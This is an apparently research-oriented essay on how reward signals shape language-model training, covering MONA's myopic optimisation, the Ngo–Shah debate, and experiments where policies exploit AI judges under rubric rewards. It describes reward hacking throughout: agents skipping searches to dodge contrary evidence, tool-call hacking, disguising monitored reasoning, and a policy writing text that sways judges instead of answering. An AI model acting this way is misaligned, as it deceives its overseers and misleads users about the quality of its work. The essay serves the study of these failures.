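When the exhausted patient asks her question and the policy answers in a single chat reply, the judge grades everything the policy wrote, and there are no later rewards. The ordinary objective's sum of expected later rewards is therefore empty, so the length of the horizon makes no difference. The policy may still learn to write replies that look better than they are, but it can't use one step to prepare for another. This would change if the developer graded only the last message of a long conversation and applied that grade to every earlier message. The policy could then learn to steer the patient early on towards a question it can answer impressively.

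Many current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. If the judge sees only the answer, it has not approved the reasoning, yet GRPO gives every word of the reasoning the same advantage as the words of the answer. Suppose the policy reasons that the rubric for a medical question probably has an item about blood tests, and recommends a blood test for that reason. If the answer scores well, training reinforces the guess about the rubric along with the medical advice. The grade is therefore an outcome reward for the reasoning, because it reinforces whatever thinking led to a high score.

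MONA doesn't solve this problem, since it counts the reasoning and the answer as a single step when no reward or response from the environment comes between them. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments also didn't test hidden reasoning, because the monitor had access to everything the policy wrote. They advise developers to make each step no larger than an evaluator can judge accurately, and a step containing a long passage that the judge never reads doesn't meet that standard.

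Showing the reasoning to the judge also has a drawback. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, warns that monitoring intermediate reasoning can lead models to disguise it. According to Rohin Shah, who worked on MONA, many people at OpenAI preferred training on end results for safety reasons, to avoid putting pressure on the reasoning. On that view, a judge that ignores the reasoning leaves it more useful to people who read it for signs of trouble, although nobody's approval then shapes the reasoning directly.

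Suppose a developer asks for a report on treatments for chronic fatigue, and the policy makes a hundred tool calls to search, open papers and take notes before writing it. The environment responds to each call, so each is a separate step. If the only reward is the grade on the report, ordinary training gives every call credit for that grade.

Rewarding the final answer allows reward hacking that takes several steps. Suppose the rubric rewards a clear recommendation and penalises ignoring contrary evidence that appears in the policy's notes. The policy could learn to avoid searches that might turn up contrary trials, then write a confident recommendation. Skipping the searches earns nothing by itself, and the confident recommendation would lose points if the contrary trials were in the notes, but together the two steps earn a high grade. An overseer rating each search as it happened might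 well have objected to the first step.

Researchers have observed simpler versions of this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the task requires it but then guess the answer from prior knowledge. *Proof-of-Use* calls this behaviour tool-call hacking. The survey attributes it partly to rewards that depend only on the final state, which leave the intermediate steps unconstrained.

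One response is to grade the steps as well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists two recent methods that do so with rubrics. ARCO writes rubrics for each step and changes them as the policy improves. ARBOR, which trains search agents, adds rubric scores for the process to the usual reward, so the policy can still learn when several attempts have equally good results.

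However, grading the steps does not by itself shorten the horizon. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary policies received the same first-step rewards as the MONA policies but still hacked, because the final reward also counted towards the first step. The loan policies almost never triggered the monitor that checked their text for nationality. A policy that earns both step grades and a final grade has a reason to make its steps look acceptable while choosing them for their effect on the final grade. To prevent this, the developer would have to train each tool call only on the judge's opinion of it, without counting the final grade.

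That would take much more work, since the judge would have to assess a hundred calls instead of one report, and do so before knowing how they turned out. Farquhar and colleagues explained the method in a blog post, and one reader worried that such training would produce actions that look good to the judge and accomplish nothing. Another commenter replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would waste a few clicks and still get the table. The commenter also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each click, which avoids many simple errors without revealing how the whole task ends.

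The grade on a long report is the judge's opinion of the report, but it also rewards the earlier tool calls for what they led to. Calling the whole arrangement "approval-based" overlooks the model's incentive to set up a good grade many steps in advance.

### MONA and training on human feedback

MONA's researchers consider it close to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically rewards each reply separately and is therefore already myopic. They think training on single replies avoids multi-step reward hacking and is safer in this respect than training on the result of a whole task.

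MONA can let an agent optimise a reward from the environment over a limited number of steps, in addition to the overseer's approval. If the horizon extends M steps beyond the current step i, the agent maximises the expected rewards up to step i+M, plus the overseer's approval of what it does next. A developer can use M to choose a point between training on approval alone and ordinary training on results. A coding agent, for example, might be rewarded for whether its next few edits pass their tests, and rely on approval for whether they suit the larger project.

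Replacing human raters with an AI judge leaves the horizon unchanged if the judge still grades single replies. Moving the judge to the end of a hundred-step task makes the horizon much longer, even with the same judge and rubric. The second change may affect what the policy learns more than the first, but it is easy to miss if one asks only whether a person or a model does the scoring.

Shah describes training on process and training on outcomes as a spectrum. He says he would never have objected to outcome-based training on short tasks with verifiable rewards, and cares far more about the distinction on long tasks whose success is hard to define. By this standard, the fatigue report is a more serious case than the single chat reply or a maths problem with a known answer. The task is long, nobody can fully specify what a good report is, and one grade at the end rewards everything that came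 before.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. He argued first that it makes supervision much harder. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply and then reward or penalise the agent for what happened. A myopic trainer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, learned from a simple reward for winning. Myopic training would have required someone to understand the value of each move, which Ngo thinks would have delayed the program by years or decades.

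Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this drawback. They say MONA would have made AlphaGo's most famous move, which looked like a blunder to experts, difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They consider the loss worthwhile when the reward may be wrong and nobody can tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one. This problem hardly arises in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

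Ngo's second point is that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. To predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of, an agent may have to work out the long-term consequences itself. He also shows that for any approval function M there is an ordinary reward that favours the same behaviour. In state s, with action a leading to state s′, that reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

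where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The subtraction cancels whatever the agent could gain by moving to a situation where it can expect high approval. This equivalence is correct, but it depends on the subtraction. A developer who adds up a judge's ratings over a long task doesn't normally subtract anything, so the agent can still gain by steering towards situations that the judge overrates.

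Ngo's third point concerns manipulation. An agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time might plan a book that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph well, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and the propaganda may sway her as she does so. Ngo argues that if her predictions are too vague for that to happen, they will also be too vague to train an agent that can compete with ordinary ones.

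Shah agrees that myopic training need not lead to myopic thinking, and that having to forecast handicaps the supervisor. He still defends myopic training because he thinks small errors in a reward for results can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles because the automatic reward favoured it. A person rating each action would not have approved. Ngo thinks a person could notice and penalise the same behaviour under ordinary training. Shah mostly accepts this about the boat, but thinks people are better at rating actions than at designing rewards.

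Ngo and Shah came to agree on where they disagree. Ngo thinks a supervisor of a capable agent can rate an action only by estimating its consequences, in which case she might as well wait and observe them. Shah thinks she could also judge actions in other ways if she is more capable than the agent, and he expects AI assistance could keep her ahead. The MONA experiments support Shah on one point, since rewards based on results led to hacking and rewards based on forecasts avoided it. The experiments don't show that forecasts remain good enough on hard tasks. Shah's argument also assumes a strong overseer, which a developer lacks when training a strong policy with a cheap AI judge.

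## What happens when models are trained hard against an AI judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the judge's quality matters. They trained copies of one small policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science prompts, and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge did so on 92.1%. The policy wrote about a million answers in each medical run, so it had many chances to produce answers that its judge misgraded.

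A rubric reward can rise without the answers getting better, either because the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

### Errors by the judge

Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on 300 test prompts. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those the training judge accepted now but had rejected 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejected:

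exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. The criterion's weight is w, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits the answer to the exhausted patient for recommending a blood test (weight 5) and for asking about diet and blood loss (weight 2), but all three panel members reject only the second. The exploitation rate for that answer is 2/7, or 29%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member agrees with the training judge.

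With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In weak-judge medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The policy improved for a while. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score for the policy's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

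Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% were cases where the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement. In about 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of errors for the policy to exploit, but fewer of them.

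If a rubric score is meant to convey the rubric author's approval, it did so less and less as training against the weak judge went on. By the end, most of the new credit went to criteria that three better judges, using the same rubric, all marked as unmet.

A developer who trains with a cheap judge usually can't afford to run such a panel throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

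gap = average of [ log P(answer, rubric hidden) − log P(answer, rubric shown) ]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score did not indicate when to stop training.

The same check showed that the untrained policy, when given the medical rubrics, already scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score that training with the weak judge achieved without them. The policy could already meet most of the criteria, so much of what it had to learn was which ones to expect. This is consistent with an approval signal, which one would expect to teach a policy to anticipate somebody's standard.

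### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the policy trained by the strong judge on medical prompts with the original model. When the three panel models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

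| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To explain this, the researchers classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of something bad, such as a false statement. Faults are harder to list in advance than good features. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

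The answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was hardly any higher. The extra errors therefore seem to have come mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining with more penalties in the rubric.

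The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating without rubrics fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which put 22.5% of the weight on absence. But those criteria can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy was trained on the other set of rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings saw neither set. Differences between the prompts are a more likely reason.

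The judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the 78.4% therefore reflects a preference that the researchers wrote into the instructions. That preference is reasonable for medical advice, and the original rubrics could have included it.

A better judge can't close a gap of this kind, because it applies an incomplete rubric more faithfully, and the policy then satisfies that rubric at the expense of whatever its author left out. Using the strong judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science, but judges without rubrics still preferred the original model in all four main runs.

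### High scores that mislead other judges

Mahmoud and colleagues could detect judge errors because their panel was harder to fool than the training judge. An experiment at Meta shows what can happen when the evaluator is no harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores counted as correct by definition. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, trained policies against those judges, and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

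Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Policies trained with the immediate judges showed a familiar pattern in which their training scores approached the maximum of 9 while their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Policies trained with the reasoning judges ended up with very high scores from both their training judge and the gold-standard judge.

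When the researchers read about 100 of the most successful policy's answers, they found that it consistently wrote text that influenced the judge instead of doing what the user asked. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to counter this, without success. The same answers also worked on a different model, GPT-4.1, in a public test with a different format. The policy, which had only eight billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing in that test, ahead of several much stronger models. Policies trained from two other starting models did not transfer to this test nearly as well.

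Rubrics did not make the immediate judges safe to train against. When Liu and colleagues gave one of them rubrics written by the gold-standard judge, its agreement with that judge rose from 0.878 to 0.897, where 1 is perfect. That was slightly higher than the 0.893 of a successful reasoning judge, but the policy trained with the rubric-aided judge still ended up with high training scores and low gold-standard ones. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be on answers from a policy trained to maximize its scores.

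This result casts some doubt on the idea that a rubric score becomes trustworthy once it reliably reflects a better judge's approval. The policies won the approval of the judge whose opinion defined success, but their answers were useless. This is a mild case of the distorted judgement that Christiano worried about. Letting the judge reason for longer raised the policies' scores but did not prevent the distortion.

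### Quality, bias and noise

Experiments on natural judges have a common difficulty. A judge may have dozens of biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

One definition of reward hacking is that the average bias in the judge's scores rises during training while true quality stays flat or falls. Under GRPO, random noise and any bias that all answers share largely cancel out, so training responds to biases that favour some answers over others. The policy can exploit such a bias only if it can produce the favoured feature.

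The researchers added a known bias to an ordinary AI judge. A second judge checked each answer for one feature of style or format and gave a bonus of 0.5 if it was present, so an answer with the feature could beat one that the ordinary judge scored almost half a point higher. They trained a small policy in eight settings, with four biases on each of two datasets, and tracked the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

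Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. Hacking started earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers more often. On the instruction-following dataset, it began at step 116 for a feature slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and at step 478 for one clearly less common in good answers. The pattern was the same on HealthBench. Six runs are few, but they suggest that a policy first exploits the biases that are hardest to distinguish from real quality.

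The damage varied as well. Training without the added bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bias, final scores ranged from 36.1 to 44.4, so some policies still improved on the original model and one ended up well below it.

Wang and colleagues use the ordinary judge's score as a proxy for true quality, though that judge presumably has biases of its own. The equation also doesn't define true quality, which matters more for classifying the reward. True quality could be the score a careful physician would give on reflection, or the patient's chance of recovery. A developer who holds either view can accept the same equation and experiments.

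### Attempts to fix the reward

*Rubric Dropout* varies the rubrics during training by removing a random 30% to 50% of each one's criteria at every step. The judge scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many respects still tends to score higher.

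The experiment compared the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per word. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on the hard HealthBench conversations peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down without making one score fall while the other rose.

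Late in training, dropout raised the stronger judge's average score for the largest policy tested from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It hardly changed the peak, and scores still fell afterwards. In science they fell 16.4 points from the peak with the higher dropout rate, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout therefore reduces the loss from training too long, but a developer who stopped the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have got a slightly better policy than one who used dropout and carried on.

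Random removal works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant that removes similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it gave better results in both subjects.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy extra ones. It proposes protocol-level rubrics, which sort the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The judge's description of each group also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit.

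In the exhausted patient's rubric, one group might combine the blood test (5 points) with avoiding untested high-dose iron (4 points), and the other two criteria would stay separate. Answer A, which was sound but asked no questions, keeps its 12 of 14 points. Answer B, which recommended the iron, falls from 10 points to 5, and answer C, which was sympathetic but empty, falls from 4 to 0. B's advantage changes from 0.39 to about −0.14, so training now discourages it.

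The paper tests this with two scores. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, which ask, for instance, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. These are the results for a medical policy of four billion parameters:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
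| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by more than half while the score that developers usually report rose. Limiting length or changing the weights did almost nothing. The new method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and having the judge give one score for the whole rubric did about as well. Both methods used the same underlying criteria as the weighted sum, so the way a program combines verdicts matters. But most of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults could account for much of it.

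A test on the untrained model's answers supports the point about incentives. Deleting an answer's key recommendation lowered the weighted-sum reward by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary, risky medical test left it about the same. Developers can run this kind of check before training. After training, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, for reasons the researchers can't yet explain.

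Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, concentrate on credit for things an answer doesn't contain. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had another model delete whatever met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Their method has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the credit:

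credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

The method also rewrites vague criteria during training and gives more weight to requirements that the policy keeps failing to meet. For the medical conversations and image tasks, a small reader model answers factual questions using only the policy's answer, as a further check on whether that answer contains the information.

Fan and Yoon tested three policies on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. With their new reward, the policies reached 78.4%, 76.8% and 72.0% accuracy, compared with 72.4%, 70.0% and 51.6% under ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. Other recent training algorithms came within two points of these higher scores with a fixed rubric, so the gain over ordinary GRPO overstates the new reward's contribution. Each result comes from a single run.

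On PubMedQA, ordinary rubric training had already raised the first policy's accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4%. The rubrics for this task included the correct answer, so the judge was partly comparing the policy's decision with an established label. Training against an AI judge can greatly improve factual accuracy when the rubric gives the judge the correct answer.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *RAR^2* (2026) asks the judge for several verdicts on each criterion and drops the criteria on which the verdicts differ. This reduces noise but can't remove a bias that the judge repeats every time. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded 3,082 answers that contained claims of their own quality, telling the judge to give no credit for such claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Because the answers were the same, the drop shows that much of the original reward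 came from how the judge read them rather than from the rubric.

### Preference reward models and coding tests

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in 2023, when they trained policies against preference reward models and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score peaked and then declined as training continued. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same pattern for rubric rewards, and Liu and colleagues modelled their experiment on the 2023 one.

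A preference reward model gives an indirect approval signal, but this resemblance is weak support for the approval label, because policies also game rewards that involve no approval. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes precautions in training a model to fix code, where the main reward came from running tests. The developers ran each submission in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests, and removed files that might reveal the solution. They also used an AI judge's opinion to protect the test-based reward. The judge inspected submissions that passed, and any it classified as hacks received no reward.

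Any imperfect reward can fail in this way when a policy is trained hard enough against it, so we can't tell from the rise and fall alone what kind of signal a rubric score is. How the policy gets its undeserved reward is more informative. When a rubric omits conciseness, or a test suite omits a difficult input, the policy meets the stated requirements and neglects the rest. This failure fits an approval signal and an outcome signal equally well.

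Liu and colleagues' policy still failed to answer, but it raised its reward by influencing the judge's assessment of that failure. This is possible only when the reward depends on an opinion, and not when a program compares a diagnosis with the patient's record. That is good evidence for grouping rubric scores with approval signals, at least when the judge has no established fact to check against. Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between gaming explicit rules under verifiable rewards and exploiting a judge's preferences, which is subtler.

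The experiments also limit the claim that a rubric score can stand in for results. Early in training, the weaker judge's score usually rose with the stronger judge's, so it was a fair proxy for quality. Later it became a poor one, though neither the rubric nor the judge had changed. A patient's recovery, by contrast, is still what the developer wants however long training lasts. All of these rubric experiments rewarded single replies, so they don't show what happens when a policy can set up a good grade over many steps.

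### AI judges as the yardstick

In most of this research, the "true" quality of an answer is another AI judge's opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they checked this on answers from older models that had not been trained against a judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, agreement on ordinary answers failed to predict success. The researchers would have reported excellent policies if they had relied only on the gold-standard judge's scores, but they read the answers and found the problem.

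An AI model used to measure the damage can also exaggerate it or be unreliable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models to compare trained policies with the original, without rubrics. In medicine both preferred the original, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. In science, one preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so whether rubric training seemed to have improved the policy depended on the judge. A judge's preferences can also shape the policy in unintended ways. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with one leading model as judge led to longer answers, more of which ran into the length limit.

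The few human evaluations are more favourable to rubric training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an annotator made blind comparisons of 100 pairs of science answers, preferring the trained policy in 72 and the original in 6. But the annotator also saw the reference answer and the titles of the rubric's criteria, so this didn't test whether the answers were better by some other standard. The original was also a base model, which is easy to improve on because it has had little training in answering questions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that non-expert annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of blind comparisons and the original in 8.7%, with the rest tied. It presents this result only as a rough check.

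On tests with fixed answers, the effects were much smaller than the collapse in appropriateness and went in both directions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, weighted-sum training lowered the smaller medical policy's accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 62.6%. Science training raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1% to 44.7%. The exam questions show that the medical policy kept most of its medical knowledge, but they can't detect an emergency referral hidden in the middle of a very long reply.

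The evidence that weak judges give undeserved credit is strong, because several teams found it with different policies and judges, and the deletion test shows it without relying on an overall quality rating. The evidence that training against a strong judge still leads to worse answers is weaker, because it comes mainly from models that rated shorter and more accurate replies higher, partly because they were instructed to. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask physicians, whose standard the rubric was supposed to capture, to compare the original and trained policies' replies without a rubric. That comparison would show whether physicians see the same decline.

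## Whether rubric rewards are a third kind of signal

Mahmoud and colleagues could count a judge's errors separately from a rubric's omissions because the rubric was a written standard independent of the judge. Nobody could do this with a user's rating, because if a user gives a reply three stars out of five, no separate standard shows that the score should have been four. This is a good reason to suspect that rubric rewards differ in kind from ordinary approval.

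### The case for a separate category

An AI judge applying a rubric does a similar job to a building inspector. The inspector checks a new house against a code that other people wrote before the house was designed, and an owner whose house fails can look up the rule and dispute the result. A pass means more than the inspector's personal approval, but it doesn't show that the house has survived a storm.

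*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* follows this model closely. GPT-5 writes a rubric from each prompt alone, before the policy produces any answers, and the judge applies the same criteria to every answer. A judge with a criterion about evidence has to check whether an answer cites any, even when the answer is impressive enough that a reader may forget to ask. The paper compares this to verifiable rewards because the conditions for success exist before training starts, though it accepts that those conditions are only partly verifiable.

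People can also correct a written standard. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that a reward should come from reasoning under "inspectable, editable principles", whereas a preference reward model compresses people's preferences into an opaque number. The Japanese physicians who reviewed HealthBench could see that one criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and they changed it. If a preference reward model had learned the same requirement from Brazilian annotators, the physicians would have had no written criterion to edit.

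The person who sets the standard doesn't have to apply it. Gunjal and colleagues ask for criteria that a reader without expert knowledge could check, so in principle the judge only has to read carefully, because the medical expertise is already in the rubric.

There is some evidence that the resulting score differs from expert approval. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a test on legal tasks in which comparing answers in pairs recovered their quality ranking with a correlation of 0.908, while rubric scores reached 0.150. If a rubric score were simply expert approval in written form, the two figures should have been much closer. But the gap could also mean that the rubric measured the same thing badly.

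Many rubric rewards lack at least one of these features. *Open Rubric System* writes its criteria after seeing the two answers it compares. In some designs, the same model both writes and applies the rubric. Implicit aggregation, which worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, doesn't score the items separately.

Test suites for code also have all of these features. A programmer can write the tests before the program exists, anyone can read them, and a computer runs them one by one. Bhattarai and colleagues describe the rubric reward as a "partial-credit" signal, but tests can give partial credit too. *T1* (2026), a project that trains agents on long computer tasks, began by rewarding only complete solutions. Many tasks were too hard for the agent, so attempts that met some requirements scored zero, the same as those that met none. The developers switched to a reward based on the separate checks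 within each task, which let the agent learn from partial progress without an AI judge. The main difference between a rubric and a test suite is therefore that a language model decides whether each rubric item is met.

### Sorting the criteria one by one

On a rival view, a rubric reward is only a mixture, in which facts settle some criteria and opinions settle others. The exhausted patient's rubric is a convenient test. Suppose its author adds two criteria to the original four, one about the dose of iron tablets and one about tone:

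| Criterion | Weight | What would settle it | What is left to opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests iron deficiency and recommends a blood test | 5 | Reading the reply | Very little |
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | 3 | Comparing the reply with a guideline | How many signs are enough |
| Asks about diet and blood loss | 2 | Reading the reply | Whether a vague question counts |
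| Tells her to take high-dose iron before any test | −4 | Reading the reply | Little, once someone defines a high dose |
| Gives the correct dose to take if the test confirms a deficiency | 3 | Comparing a number with a reference | Nothing, once someone has chosen the reference |
| Has a reassuring tone | 1 | A reader's impression | Nearly everything |

Opinion dominates only the criterion about tone, which carries 1 of the 18 points, but most of the other 17 still require judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that a program should check only values that appear in the answer, not judgements about it. For the blood test, a language model could read the reply and output "yes", and a program could then confirm that "yes" equals "yes", but the model would already have made the decision. By this rule, a program should check only the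 dose, which carries 3 points.

Yu and colleagues built a system around this distinction to train a model that answers questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model finds the relevant value in the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the rest, an AI judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data were checkable. Many of their questions had a short, definite answer, so the share would probably be much lower for medical advice.

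They also tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. Wrong but plausible answers got undeserved credit on 3.2% of the program-checked criteria and 8.7% of the judged ones. For answers designed to attack the grader, the rates were 21.4% for program-checked criteria and 13.7% for judged ones. The program compares values reliably, but a language model still has to find them, and a hostile answer can mislead that model. Even so, removing the program raised undeserved credit on the attacks from 18.0% to 21.2% overall.

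The mixture view is therefore right that criteria differ and that a developer can treat them differently. But it becomes misleading when people mistake the checkable criteria for outcomes, because none of the six criteria depends on what happens to the patient. Whether a reply recommends a blood test is a fact about the reply, but the five points for recommending it reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the rubric.

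This exposes a gap in the usual definitions. A program that searched the reply for the words "blood test" would count as an outcome signal, because nobody's opinion could change its result, yet the policy could satisfy it just by printing those words. Such checks measure compliance with a written standard. They involve less opinion than a doctor's mark out of ten but reveal much less than a patient's recovery, which is the best argument for giving them their own category.

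### What researchers call the method

Gunjal and colleagues present rubric rewards as a generalisation of verifiable ones, since a rubric whose only item is a match with the known answer is a verifiable reward. That is correct, but rubrics generalise approval rewards in the same way. If the only item is "the doctor likes this reply", the score is a pure approval signal. So we can't tell from this argument which kind of signal a typical rubric provides.

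Other researchers also start from verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues describe rubric training as replacing the rule-based verifier with an AI judge, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) discusses rubrics among the "weaker supervision signals" that replace formal verification.

Liu and colleagues instead group AI judges with human and AI feedback, as the usual sources of reward when nobody can check an answer directly. They use a single term for AI judges and preference reward models. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) goes further and defines the best rubric as the one closest to people's preferences. Its method generates five candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that people have compared, then checks whether each rubric supports the choice people made. The paper calls this "verifiable rubric generation", although the check verifies agreement with people's opinions.

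Liu and colleagues use the word in a similar way. They trained their reasoning judges with a "verifiable reward" for matching the gold-standard judge's scores, which ran from 0 to 9. For a predicted score ŝ and a gold-standard score s, the reward was

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A judge that predicted 6 when the gold-standard judge had given 9 would earn a reward of 0.89. A program can compute this reward exactly, but the gold-standard score is itself another model's opinion. A reward can therefore be easy to verify without being based on facts.

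*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of training: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as rewards. *RubricHub* (2026) has much the same list. Both lists come from brief overviews of training methods, so they may reflect the order in which the methods appeared as much as any difference in kind.

Mahmoud and colleagues write that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives". In their account, the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, but the developer wants some underlying quality that the rubric only approximates. *Rubric Dropout* also calls the score a proxy, and says it is weak partly because it stays fixed during training. "Proxy" is accurate, but it doesn't rule out the labels "approval" and "outcome", because a rubric can be a proxy for either a physician's considered approval or the patient's recovery.

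Surveys from 2026 don't agree on a classification. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) divide rewards into those from models, those from rules and those the policy generates itself. They put AI judges in the model-based group with preference reward models. They also argue that training on human, AI and verifiable feedback differs mainly in what the reward means, since the algorithms have much the same structure. Their literature search ended in April 2025, before most of the work on rubric training, so their lack of a main category for rubrics is weak evidence against having one.

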